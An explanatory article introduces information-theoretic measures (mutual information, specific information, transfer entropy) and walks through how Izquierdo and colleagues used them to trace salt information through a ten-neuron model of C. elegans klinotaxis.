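# Tracing information through a small neural network with mutual information, and what the traces explain

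## Mutual information and how it is measured inside a network

Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from information theory, the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Neuroscientists use it to measure how much a nerve cell's activity reveals about a sound or a smell, and researchers who build artificial networks use it in the same way to study artificial neurons.

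An artificial neural network is a set of simple units, called neurons, that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths. Sensors receive a stimulus, the neurons behind them combine the signals, and the last neurons drive an output such as a movement. Researchers train the network either by gradient descent, which adjusts the connections in small steps to reduce error, or by evolutionary search, which mutates many networks and keeps the best performers. Both methods can produce a network that works without anyone understanding how. To investigate, researchers can present many stimuli, record every neuron, and compute the mutual information between the stimulus and each neuron at each moment. A neuron's information trace plots these values over time. Together, the traces show when information about the stimulus reaches each part of the network and when it fades.

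### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose a stimulus S, say a change in the strength of a smell, takes one of four values, −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal chance. Entropy is the average uncertainty about it:

H(S) = Σ p(s) log₂ [1/p(s)]

Here p(s) is the probability of the value s, and the sum runs over all the values. Each of the four values has probability 1/4, and log₂ 4 is 2, so the entropy is 2 bits. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) describes bits as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out a value. Here the two questions could be "Is it positive?" and "Is it one of the extreme values?" Entropy is lower when some values are more likely than others, and zero when only one value can occur.

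Now add a neuron R that responds only to increases, an ON neuron. It outputs 0 for both negative values, 1 for the value 1, and 2 for the value 2. An observer who sees a 1 or a 2 knows the stimulus exactly. An observer who sees a 0 still has two equally likely candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Zeros occur half the time, so the average uncertainty that remains is 0.5 bits. This remainder is the conditional entropy:

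H(S|R) = Σ p(s,r) log₂ [1/p(s|r)]

where p(s,r) is the probability of stimulus s and response r occurring together, and p(s|r) is the probability of s when the response is r. Mutual information is the uncertainty that the response removes:

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R) = Σ p(s,r) log₂ [p(s,r) / (p(s) p(r))]

For the ON neuron this is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. The fraction in the second form compares how often a stimulus and a response occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For unrelated variables the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the mutual information are both 0. The formula is also symmetric, so the stimulus carries as much information about the response as the response does about the stimulus.

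Mutual information depends on how the outputs group the stimuli, not on the output values themselves. A neuron that outputs 2, 2, 1 and 0 also carries 1.5 bits, although increases silence it. The relationship doesn't have to be linear either. A neuron that outputs 2, 1, 1 and 2 has no correlation with the stimulus, yet it carries 1 bit because it separates large changes from small ones. Because the measure is so general, a value in bits doesn't identify a mechanism. Timme and Lapish point out that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, the number doesn't show whether the link between them excites or inhibits.

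### Specific information

The average of 1.5 bits hides the fact that the ON neuron is much better at increases than at decreases. Specific information is the same kind of measure for a single value of the stimulus:

I(S=s;R) = Σ p(r|s) {log₂ [1/p(s)] − log₂ [1/p(s|r)]}

The sum runs over the responses. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explain specific information as the average reduction in the surprise of s for an observer who learns the response. Surprise grows as a value becomes less probable, and each of the four values starts with a surprise of 2 bits. When the stimulus is 1 or 2, the response removes both bits. When the stimulus is −2 or −1, the neuron is silent and the observer still has two candidates, so the response removes 1 bit.

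| Stimulus | ON output | ON specific information | OFF output | OFF specific information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 1 bit | 2 | 2 bits |
| −1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 | 2 bits |
| 1 | 1 | 2 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 2 | 2 bits | 0 | 1 bit |

Averaging the ON column gives back 1.5 bits. Silence carries information because it rules out half the values. Izquierdo, Williams and Beer found this "negative logic" in the sensory cells of a simulated worm (*Information Flow through a Model of the C. elegans Klinotaxis Circuit*, 2015).

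Another definition of specific information starts from one particular response r and takes H(S) − H(S|r), the change in total uncertainty when an observer sees r. It gives the same numbers in the example above, but it can be negative. Suppose a stimulus is absent nine times out of ten, so that its entropy is only 0.47 bits. A response that makes presence and absence equally likely raises the uncertainty to 1 bit, so by this definition it carries −0.53 bits. The advantage of this definition is additivity, meaning that the information from successive observations adds up. Williams and Beer cite proofs by DeWeese and Meister that it is the only additive measure and that the surprise-based definition is the only one that is never negative, so no measure has both properties.

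Izquierdo and colleagues chose the surprise version because it was the most common, and they acknowledged that the field had no consensus. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, call this version questionable because it is not additive. They object mainly to methods that use it to divide up the information in several variables. The objection is weaker for a plot of how well one neuron distinguishes each stimulus, which doesn't require adding up successive observations.

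### Adding a second neuron

The right-hand side of the table describes an OFF neuron, which mirrors the ON neuron and also carries 1.5 bits. Together, the two neurons produce a different pair of outputs for each stimulus, so the pair carries 2 bits, all the information there is about the stimulus. Adding their separate values gives 3 bits because both neurons separate increases from decreases, and the sum counts that bit twice. Information that several neurons each carry is called redundancy.

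To find what the OFF neuron adds for an observer who already sees the ON neuron, one needs conditional mutual information:

I(S;R₂|R₁) = H(S|R₁) − H(S|R₁,R₂)

With the ON neuron as R₁, 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain, which the OFF neuron removes. The total information is therefore 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits.

A pair of neurons can also carry more information than the sum of what each carries alone. Suppose two neurons give matching outputs for one of two equally likely stimuli and differing outputs for the other, while each neuron outputs 0 and 1 equally often in both cases. Neither neuron alone then carries any information about the stimulus, but the pair carries 1 bit. This is called synergy, and it is the main argument for measuring groups of neurons.

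### Where the probabilities come from

All these formulas need probabilities. In living neurons, some of these come from noise. The same tone evokes a slightly different response each time, so the experimenter repeats it to estimate how the responses are distributed. But many small model networks are deterministic, so the same stimulus from the same starting state always produces the same response. It is not obvious what a probability could mean in such a network.

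The experimenter supplies the probabilities. As Izquierdo and colleagues explain, a distribution over the inputs induces one over every variable in the network. If the four stimuli are equally common, the ON neuron outputs 0 half the time and 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each. Because the stimulus determines the output, knowing the stimulus leaves no uncertainty about the output. The mutual information between them therefore equals the entropy of the output, which is again 1.5 bits.

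The number therefore depends on both the neuron and the choice of stimuli. The same ON neuron carries no information when the stimuli are only −2 and −1, but carries the full 1 bit available when they are only 1 and 2. If increases make up three quarters of the stimuli, each decrease becomes rarer and more surprising. Silence then carries 2 bits about each decrease, while the neuron's graded outputs carry only 1.4 bits about each increase, so the same neuron now appears to specialise in decreases rather than increases.

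Experimenters often choose a uniform distribution. Izquierdo and colleagues used one in their main analysis because physiologists had used one on the real sensory cells. *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy*, a study of hearing based on recordings from living brains, also used one, presenting 48 sounds equally often. A uniform distribution is easy to interpret, but it need not resemble the inputs the network receives during its task.

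To make a trace, the researcher puts the network in a fixed starting state, presents one stimulus, and records every neuron until the response is over, then resets the network and repeats the process with the next stimulus. In the simplest version, the experiment is open loop, which means that the researcher fixes the input and the network's actions do not change what it senses. For each moment after the start, the researcher makes a table of stimuli against responses and computes the mutual information from that table alone. Before the stimulus arrives, the ON neuron's trace is at 0 because the neuron is in the same state in every run. When its output differs between stimuli, the trace rises to 1.5 bits. If the neuron later returns to rest in every run, the trace returns to 0.

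### Binning

The ON neuron's outputs are whole numbers, so they are easy to count. Most model neurons, however, have continuous activity, and the same exact value almost never occurs twice. Researchers usually solve this by binning, which means dividing the range of activity into intervals and counting how often the activity falls into each.

The choice of intervals affects the result. Splitting the ON neuron's range from 0 to 2 into two equal halves, with the value 1 in the upper half, puts the outputs 1 and 2 in the same interval and lowers the measured information to 1 bit. Three equal intervals separate them and restore the 1.5 bits. Equal-width intervals also handle outliers badly. If the largest output were 10 instead of 2, two equal intervals would put 0, 0 and 1 in one interval and 10 in the other, giving 0.81 bits. Timme and Lapish prefer intervals that each contain the same number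 of observations. With two such intervals, the result is 1 bit whether the largest output is 2 or 10, although this method discards the shape of the distribution.

Finer bins are not always better. Suppose the ON neuron is not quite silent and outputs 0.01 and 0.02 for the two negative values. A coarse grid gives 1.5 bits and a fine enough grid gives 2, and the dispute over binning is mainly about whether the extra half bit means anything. Izquierdo and colleagues used 2,200 stimulus presentations and 50 bins for each neuron's output. They accepted that the amounts depend on bin size and relied only on which neurons carry more information and where the peaks and troughs lie. That pattern held from 20 bins to 200. They also divided every value by the entropy of the stimulus, so that 1 means the stimulus can be identified exactly. On that scale, the ON neuron's 1.5 bits become 0.75.

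Too few observations cause a different error. If a neuron that fires at random is recorded once for each of the four stimuli, and the four responses happen to fall into four different bins, the neuron appears to identify the stimulus perfectly. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025) warn that this bias can be as large as the true information, and their software toolbox for neural data, *MINT*, includes six methods of correcting it. Timme and Lapish mention an informal rule of more than ten observations for each possible combination of states.

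### Transfer entropy

If two neurons each carry 1.5 bits about the stimulus, one may have passed the information to the other, or both may have received it from a third. Mutual information cannot settle this, since it is symmetric. Comparing one neuron's past with the other's present helps less than one might expect. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, pointed out that a time delay still does not separate exchanged information from a shared history or a shared input, and introduced transfer entropy to do so:

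T(Y→X) = I(X_t ; Y_{t−1} | X_{t−1})

Transfer entropy from Y to X is the information that Y's last state gives about X's next state, beyond what X's own last state gives. Schreiber's general definition allows longer histories, but Izquierdo and colleagues needed only one previous step because their model is deterministic.

Transfer entropy picks up the arrival of new information but can miss a steady influence. For example, suppose a relay neuron copies the ON neuron's previous output while the stimulus stays constant. At the first step, the ON neuron responds and the relay is still at 0. At the second step, the relay takes on the ON neuron's value, and the transfer entropy from the ON neuron to the relay is 1.5 bits. At the third step, the transfer entropy is zero. The connection still works as before, but the relay's own last state now predicts its next one, so the ON neuron adds no information.

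Transfer entropy can also attribute to one neuron an influence that depends on two. Let X and Y start as independent random bits, and let X's next state be 1 exactly when the two differ. Neither Y nor X's own past predicts X's next state alone, yet the transfer entropy from Y to X is 1 bit. *Information Flows? (2015)* argues from problems of this kind that transfer entropy does not measure flow, because it assigns to a single source an influence that has no single location. Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, keep transfer entropy but split it into a part that depends on the receiving component's state and a part that does not. In this example, the whole bit depends on the receiver's state. Timme and Lapish note that transfer entropy can also be positive when neither neuron affects the other, if a hidden third component drives both.

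Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, raise the further problem that a measure of influence does not show what information is being passed on. One brain area may drive another with signals unrelated to the stimulus. The toolbox by Lorenz and colleagues therefore includes a separate measure for the transfer of information about a chosen feature. The problem is smaller in a deterministic network that always starts from the same state. If only the stimulus differs between runs, any difference in a neuron's activity comes from the stimulus, and any information passed between neurons is about the stimulus.

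### What later neurons can and cannot gain

A general theorem, the data processing inequality, limits what any chain of neurons can do. If the stimulus affects R, and Z depends on the stimulus only through R, then

I(S;Z) ≤ I(S;R)

Later stages can lose information about the source but cannot gain any. A neuron that reads only the ON neuron cannot distinguish −2 from −1 because its input is identical in both cases. It therefore carries at most 1.5 bits about the source, and only 1 bit if it simply fires whenever the ON neuron is active.

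This rule compares a neuron with all its inputs together, so traces often seem to break it when they show each input separately. For example, a neuron that subtracts the OFF output from the ON output recovers −2, −1, 1 and 2 exactly, so it carries 2 bits, while each of its inputs carries 1.5. The rule still holds because the two inputs together carry 2 bits.

Time causes a similar confusion. Suppose the ON neuron responds briefly and goes quiet while the relay keeps the value it received. The relay's trace then shows more information than the ON neuron's, but that information came from the ON neuron's past state. If the relay also sends a signal back, as neurons in recurrent networks do, information can reappear in the ON neuron after its trace has fallen to zero. Venkatesh and colleagues deal with such loops by unrolling the network in time, drawing every neuron again at each time step,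 with connections running only from one step to the next. Once the stimulus has ended, the whole network's states at successive steps form a proper chain, so the total information about the stimulus can only hold steady or fall, even while a single neuron's trace rises. While the stimulus is still present, it can add information at every step.

### Small networks and the views of what traces are worth

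Small models suit this work because researchers can record every variable at once and repeat every stimulus as often as they like. Izquierdo and colleagues used a model of the worm because recording enough data from the living animal remained difficult. Mutual information is also easier to estimate with fewer neurons. Ten neurons with 50 bins each have almost 10¹⁷ possible joint states, and Lorenz and colleagues recommend counting states directly only for groups of two or three neurons when the data come from realistic experiments. In a small deterministic model, most of those joint states never occur, and extra runs take little computing time.

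Researchers disagree about what the traces explain. Izquierdo and colleagues argue that they can reveal general principles of how a circuit works, even across networks whose connections differ widely. Beer, in *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, treats information theory and dynamical systems theory, which describes how a system's state changes over time, as two mathematical lenses and wants to connect the explanations they provide. Bohm and colleagues hold that information is often spread over groups of neurons, so an analysis of single neurons can miss it. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks (2018)* argues that in many deterministic networks the true mutual information between the input and a layer is either constant or infinite, so the changes in a binned trace come from the binning.

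## The case for tracing: salt information in a model worm's ten neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* eats bacteria that release salt, so steering towards salt leads it to food. Izquierdo and colleagues traced information about salt through a computer model of this behaviour, from the sensors through the interneurons and motor neurons to the bending of the neck. Their study is the strongest case for tracing because it follows a decision from end to end in a network small enough to check. They also found a route that they would not have expected from the wiring diagram.

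The worm crawls on its side and swings its head alternately towards its belly (ventrally) and its back (dorsally). It tastes salt at a single point, so it can compare the two sides only by sensing how the salt level changes as its head moves. If salt rises during a swing towards the belly, there is more salt on that side, and the worm should bend its path that way. Biologists call this gradual steering klinotaxis.

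A circuit for klinotaxis has to solve two problems. It has to combine signals from two sensors, one that responds to increases in salt and one that responds to decreases. It also has to turn the worm towards its belly when salt increases during one half of the head's cycle, and towards its back when the same increase comes during the other half. Izquierdo and colleagues used traces to find where the circuit solves each problem.

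### The circuit

The living worm has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped almost all the connections between them. Izquierdo and Beer (2013), in *Connecting a Connectome to Behavior*, searched this map for the smallest circuit that could produce salt klinotaxis. They started from ASE, the sensory cells on which salt detection mainly depends, and SMB, the neck motor neurons that set how far the head swings. The worm's neurons are so densely connected that 88% of them lie on some path between the two. Izquierdo and Beer kept only paths of three connections, the shortest length that still links every ASE cell to every SMB neuron, which left 23 neurons. They then dropped links with a single point of contact, which left only two kinds of interneuron (neurons between the sensors and the motor neurons), AIY and AIZ. Earlier experiments had implicated both in klinotaxis, although Izquierdo and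 Beer had not selected for that.

| Component | Cells | Input |
|---|---|---|
| ASE sensors | ASEL, ASER | Salt: ASEL detects increases, ASER decreases |
| AIY interneurons | AIYL, AIYR | Both sensors, and each other |
| AIZ interneurons | AIZL, AIZR | The AIY neuron on the same side, and each other |
| SMB motor neurons | SMBDL, SMBVL, SMBDR, SMBVR | The AIZ neuron on the same side, and the head-swing rhythm |
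| Neck | – | All four motor neurons |

The final L or R in a name stands for left or right, and the D or V for dorsal or ventral. Most of the connections are chemical synapses, which carry signals in one direction. Gap junctions, electrical links that pull two neurons' voltages together, connect the two AIY neurons to each other and the two AIZ neurons to each other. The head-swing rhythm is a sine wave with a 4.2-second period. It reaches the dorsal and ventral motor neurons in opposite phase, so the head bends one way and then the other.

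The sensors are graded versions of the ON and OFF neurons in the previous section. Both depend on the same comparison between recent and slightly older salt levels:

d(t) = (mean salt over the last N seconds) − (mean salt over the M seconds before that)

ASEL outputs d when d is positive and 0 otherwise. ASER outputs −d when d is negative and 0 otherwise. For an interneuron such as AIYL, the voltage V follows the equation

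τ dV/dt = −V + w₁·ASEL + w₂·ASER + g·(V′ − V)

The term −V returns the voltage to rest, and τ sets how slowly this happens. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two synapses and are negative for inhibition. The last term represents the gap junction, where V′ is the voltage of AIYR and g is the junction's strength.

AIYL transmits an output between 0 and 1 through its synapses, σ(V + θ), rather than the voltage V itself. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and the bias θ determines which voltages fall on the steep part. On the flat parts the neuron is saturated, so changes in its voltage barely affect its output.

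The AIZ and SMB neurons work in much the same way, except that each SMB neuron also has a connection to itself. The neck subtracts the ventral outputs from the dorsal ones:

turning rate = w × [(SMBDL + SMBDR) − (SMBVL + SMBVR)]

The body is a single point that moves at constant speed and changes direction at this rate.

### How evolutionary search set the connections

The map of the worm's nervous system shows which neurons connect, but for most connections nobody knew the strength, or even whether they excite or inhibit. Izquierdo and Beer left 20 values open and let an evolutionary search set them. Each search bred a population of 60 simulated worms for 300 generations. In every trial a worm started 4.5 cm from the peak of a salt gradient, facing a random direction, and crawled at 0.022 cm per second for 500 seconds. Its score was

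CI = 1 − (1/T) ∫ h(t)/h(0) dt

where h(t) is the distance from the peak at time t, and T is the length of the trial. A worm that never gets any closer scores 0. A worm that heads straight for the peak and stays there takes about 205 seconds to arrive and scores about 0.8.

The score rewards getting close quickly, by any method. The successful worms still steered much as real ones do. Their paths bent in proportion to the salt gradient across their direction of travel, as biologists had measured in living worms.

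Izquierdo and Beer ran 100 searches. Seventeen failed to produce an efficient worm, and 27 produced a circuit that scored at least 0.75. These 27 circuits form an ensemble, a set of networks from separate searches that all perform the same task well. Izquierdo and colleagues traced the best one in detail and found that the others largely share its pattern. Izquierdo and Beer required the dorsal and ventral halves of each circuit to be identical but let the left and right sides differ, so any left-right difference in the traces came from the search, not from a constraint they imposed.

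### Two tests and one procedure

In the first test, the concentration step, the salt level jumps once by a fixed amount and stays there. The sensor's output climbs for N seconds, until the recent window contains only the new level, and falls back to zero over the next M seconds. Physiologists often use such steps on living cells, and a step shows how quickly information spreads and fades.

In the second test, the salt level changes at a constant rate r. The mean level over the last N seconds is then rN/2 below the current level, and the mean over the M seconds before that is r(N + M/2) below it. The difference between the two means is r(N + M)/2, which doesn't change over time. Izquierdo and colleagues call this test an information clamp because it fixes the sensors' output, which in turn fixes the output of the AIY and AIZ neurons. Any remaining variation in the motor neurons' traces must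 come from the head-swing rhythm.

Both tests are open loop, and the procedure is the same in each:

1. Draw 2,200 changes in salt from a uniform distribution between −0.01 and 0.01, the approximate range that the model worm meets while steering.
2. Present each change to the circuit and record every sensor, neuron and neck movement over time.
3. For each component and each moment, sort the 2,200 pairs of stimulus and response into a grid, with 50 bins for the response.
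4. Smooth the counts by averaging histograms whose bin edges are slightly displaced from one another, with 12 shifts along each axis.
5. Treat the result as the joint distribution of stimulus and response at that moment, compute the mutual and specific information from it, and divide by the entropy of the stimulus.

If both axes have 50 bins, the grid has 2,500 cells, more than there are presentations. But the circuit is deterministic, so at each moment the pairs lie along a single curve and most cells stay empty. Each stimulus bin contains about 44 presentations.

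In the published analysis, Izquierdo and colleagues measured the neurons' outputs, not their voltages. So a saturated neuron can have a flat trace even if its voltage follows the stimulus closely, because its synapses transmit almost none of the voltage change. A gap junction, by contrast, transmits the voltage directly.

### From the stimulus to the neck

After a step in salt, the traces of both sensors rise sharply, hold steady and then decay. Each sensor distinguishes a different half of the steps, but the traces coincide because each is an average over all the steps.

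In the next layer, the traces of AIYL and AIYR differ. AIYL's rises almost at once and lasts as long as the sensors' response, while AIYR's is much smaller, starts later and soon vanishes. This is surprising, since both AIY neurons receive synapses from both sensors. In the layer after that, the traces of AIZL and AIZR are similar again, even though each AIZ neuron receives synapses from only one AIY neuron.

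The neck begins to respond 0.16 seconds after the step. Information remains in the sensors for 1.9 seconds and in the neck for another 0.65 seconds. During that extra time the sensors supply nothing new, so the information must come from voltages in the circuit that have not yet settled. Izquierdo and colleagues take 0.65 seconds as roughly how long the circuit is state-dependent, meaning that its recent past still affects its response. They also say the neck's response lasts 3.4 seconds in total, but their other figures imply 1.9 + 0.65 − 0.16, or about 2.4 seconds, which is close to the 2.1 seconds of a single head swing.

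The neck's trace stays high throughout the response except for a brief drop to almost zero near the middle of the rhythm's cycle. The drop follows from the neck equation and the symmetry imposed on the dorsal and ventral halves. When the rhythm crosses zero, the dorsal and ventral motor neurons receive the same input and produce the same output, so their difference is zero regardless of the salt, even though the neurons themselves still carry information. The worm's head changes bending direction at this point.

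### How much each layer keeps

The information clamp shows how much survives each stage. The figures below treat all the neurons in a layer together.

| Layer | Share of the information about the rate of change |
|---|---|
| ASE | 100% |
| AIY | 80.2% |
| AIZ | 76.3% |
| SMB | 58.2–76.2%, depending on the phase of the head swing |
| Neck | 0.08–58.6%, with an average of 48.4% |

The figures never rise from one layer to the next, as the data processing inequality requires. Izquierdo and colleagues place the largest loss at AIY, where about a fifth of the total is lost. The loss at the final step is almost as large, since the neck's highest value is 17.6 percentage points below the motor neurons' highest. At their best phase, the motor neurons retain nearly all the information that AIZ carries.

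Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the whole system preserves about half of the information the sensors pick up. If the stimulus has 50 equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and the neck's average share is about 2.7 bits. That is enough to sort the changes in salt into six or seven equally likely groups. As before, the number of bits depends on the grid.

Losing half the information is not necessarily a fault, because the worm has to choose a suitable turn, not reconstruct the exact rate at which the salt changed. The percentages don't show which details are useful and which the worm can safely discard. To find out, one has to look at which changes in salt each component distinguishes.

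### Which changes each neuron distinguishes

Specific information breaks each trace down by the size and direction of the change in salt concentration. Izquierdo and colleagues call the two sensors informationally specialised because they cover largely separate ranges of change. Like the ON and OFF neurons described earlier, each sensor identifies the changes in its own half of the range exactly and provides 1 bit about each change in the other half.

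On the same 50-value scale, a single sensor would carry 5.6 bits about half of the changes and 1 bit about the rest. The average is 3.3 bits, or 59% of the total, which is more than the neck carries. A worm with only ASEL could adjust its turns finely while salt was rising, but when salt was falling, it could detect only that salt was not rising.

Izquierdo and colleagues point out that this may be enough for a crude form of steering. Experiments on living worms partly support this. Worms with only ASER working can still find salt, but results for worms with only ASEL are mixed. In both the experiments and earlier simulations, worms with a single sensor behaved quite differently from normal ones, and their success depended heavily on their surroundings.

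AIYL is the first neuron with high information about the full range, although it distinguishes increases somewhat better than decreases. AIYR distinguishes only the very largest increases, because its bias differs from AIYL's and leaves it saturated for most stimuli. Izquierdo and colleagues call this pair informationally asymmetric. The AIZ pair is informationally symmetric, since both neurons have high information across the range, with profiles that resemble AIYL's.

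The four motor neurons are harder to compare because their information changes with the rhythm, so Izquierdo and colleagues combined the dorsal and ventral neurons on each side and used the information clamp. The right-hand pair is more informative about increases in salt, and the left-hand pair about small decreases. The right-hand pair carries more information overall, including much of what the left-hand pair carries about decreases, though the left-hand pair adds a little at particular moments. This imbalance is stronger than in most of the other successful circuits.

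By the time the signals reach the neck, they carry more information about small changes in salt than about large ones, and more about increases than about decreases. The neck's movements therefore make it easier to tell apart two slightly different small changes than two slightly different large ones.

These features make more sense in terms of the worm's direction. For a given gradient and speed, the rate at which salt changes is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the head's direction and the peak. It is greatest when the head points straight at the peak, zero at right angles to it, and most negative when the head points directly away. The neck therefore carries the most information when the worm is moving across the gradient, less when it is heading for the peak, and least when it is heading away. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that some directions of movement are more informative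 than others. The pattern also resembles the mix of salt changes that the model worm meets when it moves freely. When the analysis uses that mix, the neck's information becomes more even across stimuli.

### The route through the circuit

The traces show where information is, and transfer entropy helps show how it got there. AIYL can receive information through a synapse from each sensor and through its gap junction with AIYR. Around the time of the step, transfer is high from both sensors and close to zero from AIYR. Information about increases and decreases therefore comes together in AIYL.

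AIYR receives information from only one sensor. The published text identifies it as ASER, but the earlier preprint by Izquierdo and colleagues names ASEL. ASEL fits the rest of the results better, because AIYR distinguishes only large increases in salt and ASER is silent during every increase. Some information also reaches AIYR through the gap junction from AIYL, but too little to make up for the missing input from the other sensor.

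AIZL receives most of its information from AIYL through the synapse between them. AIZR receives its information from AIZL through the gap junction between them, and almost none from AIYR. When Izquierdo and colleagues blocked this junction, AIZR lost much of its information.

The anatomy and the traces together lead to the same conclusion without transfer entropy. AIZR distinguishes decreases in salt, and AIYR does not. If AIZR received signals only from AIYR, it could not carry more information about salt than AIYR does, so the extra information must have come through AIZR's only other input, the gap junction. This argument is more secure in the model, which contains every connection, than it would be in a living animal, where an unrecorded neuron could have supplied the information.

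Izquierdo and colleagues summarise the whole route in a diagram that they call an information architecture. It shows how much information each component carries on average, whether that information is mainly about increases or decreases, and how much passes along each connection. In the best circuit, the route runs as follows:

- Both sensors send information to AIYL, which combines it.
- AIYL passes the information to AIZL.
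- AIZL shares it with AIZR through the gap junction.
- Both AIZ neurons pass it to the motor neurons, with the larger flow running from AIZR to the right-hand pair.
- The motor neurons pass it to the neck.

The route shown in the diagram would be hard to guess from the connection strengths alone. The two AIY neurons do not carry similar information, although the sensors' synapses onto them have similar strengths. The gap junction between the AIZ neurons transfers more information than the one between the AIY neurons, although it is weaker.

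The diagram has no time axis, and it combines results from two tests, the step for the sensors and interneurons and the clamp for the motor neurons and neck. Arrow thickness also depends on how one summarises transfer entropy over time. The preprint used the maximum, and the published version used the average. Transfer entropy can miss a steady influence, so a connection with a thin arrow may still be important.

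A later model gives the route some support. After the original model appeared, physiologists found that AIY inhibits AIZ in the living worm, but in the circuit that Izquierdo and Beer analysed, it excites AIZ. Hironaka and Sumi (2025), in *A neural network model that generates salt concentration memory-dependent chemotaxis*, repeated the evolutionary search on the same ten neurons with this connection fixed as inhibitory. They followed the neurons' outputs rather than computing information, but the signals in their best circuit again ran from AIYL to AIZL, across the gap junction to AIZR and on to the motor neurons. The agreement is only moderate evidence about the worm, because the two models share their wiring and most of their assumptions.

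Values in bits also do not distinguish excitation from inhibition. When Hironaka and Sumi searched without the constraint, the best circuit steered about as well, but its AIZ neurons responded to falling salt in the opposite direction from the living worm's.

### Why the same stimulus causes opposite turns

The sensors and interneurons respond to an increase in salt in the same way wherever the head is in its swing, and the signal reaches the dorsal and ventral motor neurons at the same time. The circuit combines information about salt and head position in the motor neurons, which also receive the rhythm of the swing.

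To show this, Izquierdo and colleagues gave the step at different phases of the rhythm and measured the information in each motor neuron 50 milliseconds later, by which time the information in AIZ had stabilised. Each motor neuron carried a lot of information at some phases and little at others, and the dorsal and ventral neurons alternated. The pattern was less sharp but still clear when they averaged the information over a full cycle after the step. They call this information gating, meaning that each neuron works like a gate that the rhythm opens and closes.

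The gate results from saturation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rhythm swings each motor neuron's total input between 0 and 6. At one extreme, the dorsal neuron's input is 0 and the ventral neuron's is 6, so their outputs are 0.50 and almost 1.00. If an increase in salt adds 1 to both inputs, the dorsal output rises to 0.73 while the ventral output barely changes, so the dorsal gate is open and the ventral gate is closed. Half a cycle later, the inputs have swapped, so the ventral gate is open and the dorsal gate is closed.

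The neck responds to the difference between the two outputs. The increase in salt reduces this difference from 0.50 in favour of the ventral side to 0.27, so the ventral turn becomes shallower. If a decrease subtracts 1 from both inputs instead, the difference grows to about 0.72 and the turn becomes sharper. Half a cycle later, the same changes affect a dorsal turn in the same way, so an increase in salt always weakens the current turn and a decrease always strengthens it.

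The analysis by Izquierdo and Beer shows how this rule steers the worm. In the middle of a swing towards the belly, the head points furthest to the ventral side of the worm's overall path and is about to begin the dorsal turn that brings it back. If salt rises at that moment, the dorsal turn becomes shallower. The head doesn't come all the way back, and the worm's path is left pointing further towards the belly, where the salt was rising. If salt rises in the middle of a swing towards the back, the ventral turn becomes shallower and the path shifts towards the back. The sensory signal is identical in the two cases, but the worm turns in opposite directions. (The 2015 paper describes the direction of this effect in two contradictory ways, but the analysis from 2013 is clear.)

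A fall in salt has the reverse effect. The returning turn becomes sharper, so the head overshoots and the path shifts away from the side where salt was falling. If a change comes at the far end of a swing, when the head points along the worm's overall path, it affects parts of a dorsal and a ventral turn about equally. The two effects cancel and the worm keeps its course, which is appropriate because the change carries no information about which side has more salt.

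For this mechanism to work, the sensory effect has to last for about one head swing. If it lasted for a whole cycle, it would weaken the next dorsal and ventral turns equally and the worm would not change course. The traces imply a response of 2.4 seconds, which is long enough to alter the returning turn but largely over before the opposite turn has finished.

In the model, the rhythm enters the circuit only at the motor neurons, so no earlier neuron could have acted as a gate. The traces alone therefore did not establish that gating happens in the motor neurons. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that in a real worm, gating could occur in any component that receives the rhythm, including the interneurons or the muscles. The traces add a measurement of when and how strongly the gates open and close.

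Experiments on living worms have since shown that a real SMB neuron combines salt information with head movement, as in the model. According to the University of Tokyo's *Follow the salt* (2024), Ayaka Matsumoto, Yuichi Iino and colleagues held worms in a small device that left their heads free to swing, and changed the salt around them. A decrease in salt activated the dorsal motor neuron SMBD only during a particular phase of its activity, when the neck was bending towards the belly. When the researchers activated SMBD artificially at that phase, the next bend towards the belly was shallower. This response turns the worm away from the side with less salt, as it does in the model. The experiments do not show that SMBD combines the two signals by saturation, and Matsumoto said that the molecular mechanism remains unknown.

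### What Izquierdo and colleagues conclude

Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that AIY integrates information about increases and decreases in salt, that the gap junction between the AIZ neurons makes their information symmetric, and that the SMB neurons gate the information according to the phase of the head swing. They regard each finding as a hypothesis that biologists could test in the worm.

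Their most definite prediction is that only one of the two AIY neurons combines the sensors' information, and that it doesn't share the result with the other. Both neurons could instead have combined the information independently, or one could have done so and shared the result. Only the predicted arrangement appeared consistently in the successful circuits, and it requires the search to tune the fewest values. If recordings from living worms showed something else, Izquierdo and colleagues say, the assumptions behind the minimal circuit would need to be reconsidered.

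Izquierdo and colleagues also conclude more generally that an information architecture "does not follow intuitively from the circuit's structure". They used traces to find the unequal AIY neurons and the important gap junction, but had to examine the neurons' settings to explain either one. They consider traces a complement to the study of connections and voltages, useful for deciding which parts of a circuit deserve detailed study.

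Such a guide would be useful in practice because traces require recordings of activity, and biologists' ability to record many neurons at once is improving faster than their ability to measure the strengths and electrical properties of the connections. The model worm shows what a researcher could learn from activity and a wiring diagram under ideal conditions.

How well these conclusions apply to a real worm depends on the model. Izquierdo and colleagues write that the architecture is only as good as the assumptions behind it and that key features could change as new data arrive. They list several neurons to add, including the sensory cells ADF and ASH and the interneurons AIA and AIB, all of which connect directly to the ten in the circuit. Hironaka and Sumi point out that the model simplifies the sensors. It gives ASEL a graded response, but the living neuron's response is all-or-none.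 It also keeps ASER at zero when salt rises, whereas the living neuron's voltage drops. A real ASER may therefore carry more than 1 bit about salt increases, and the two sensors' roles may be less distinct than the model's traces suggest.

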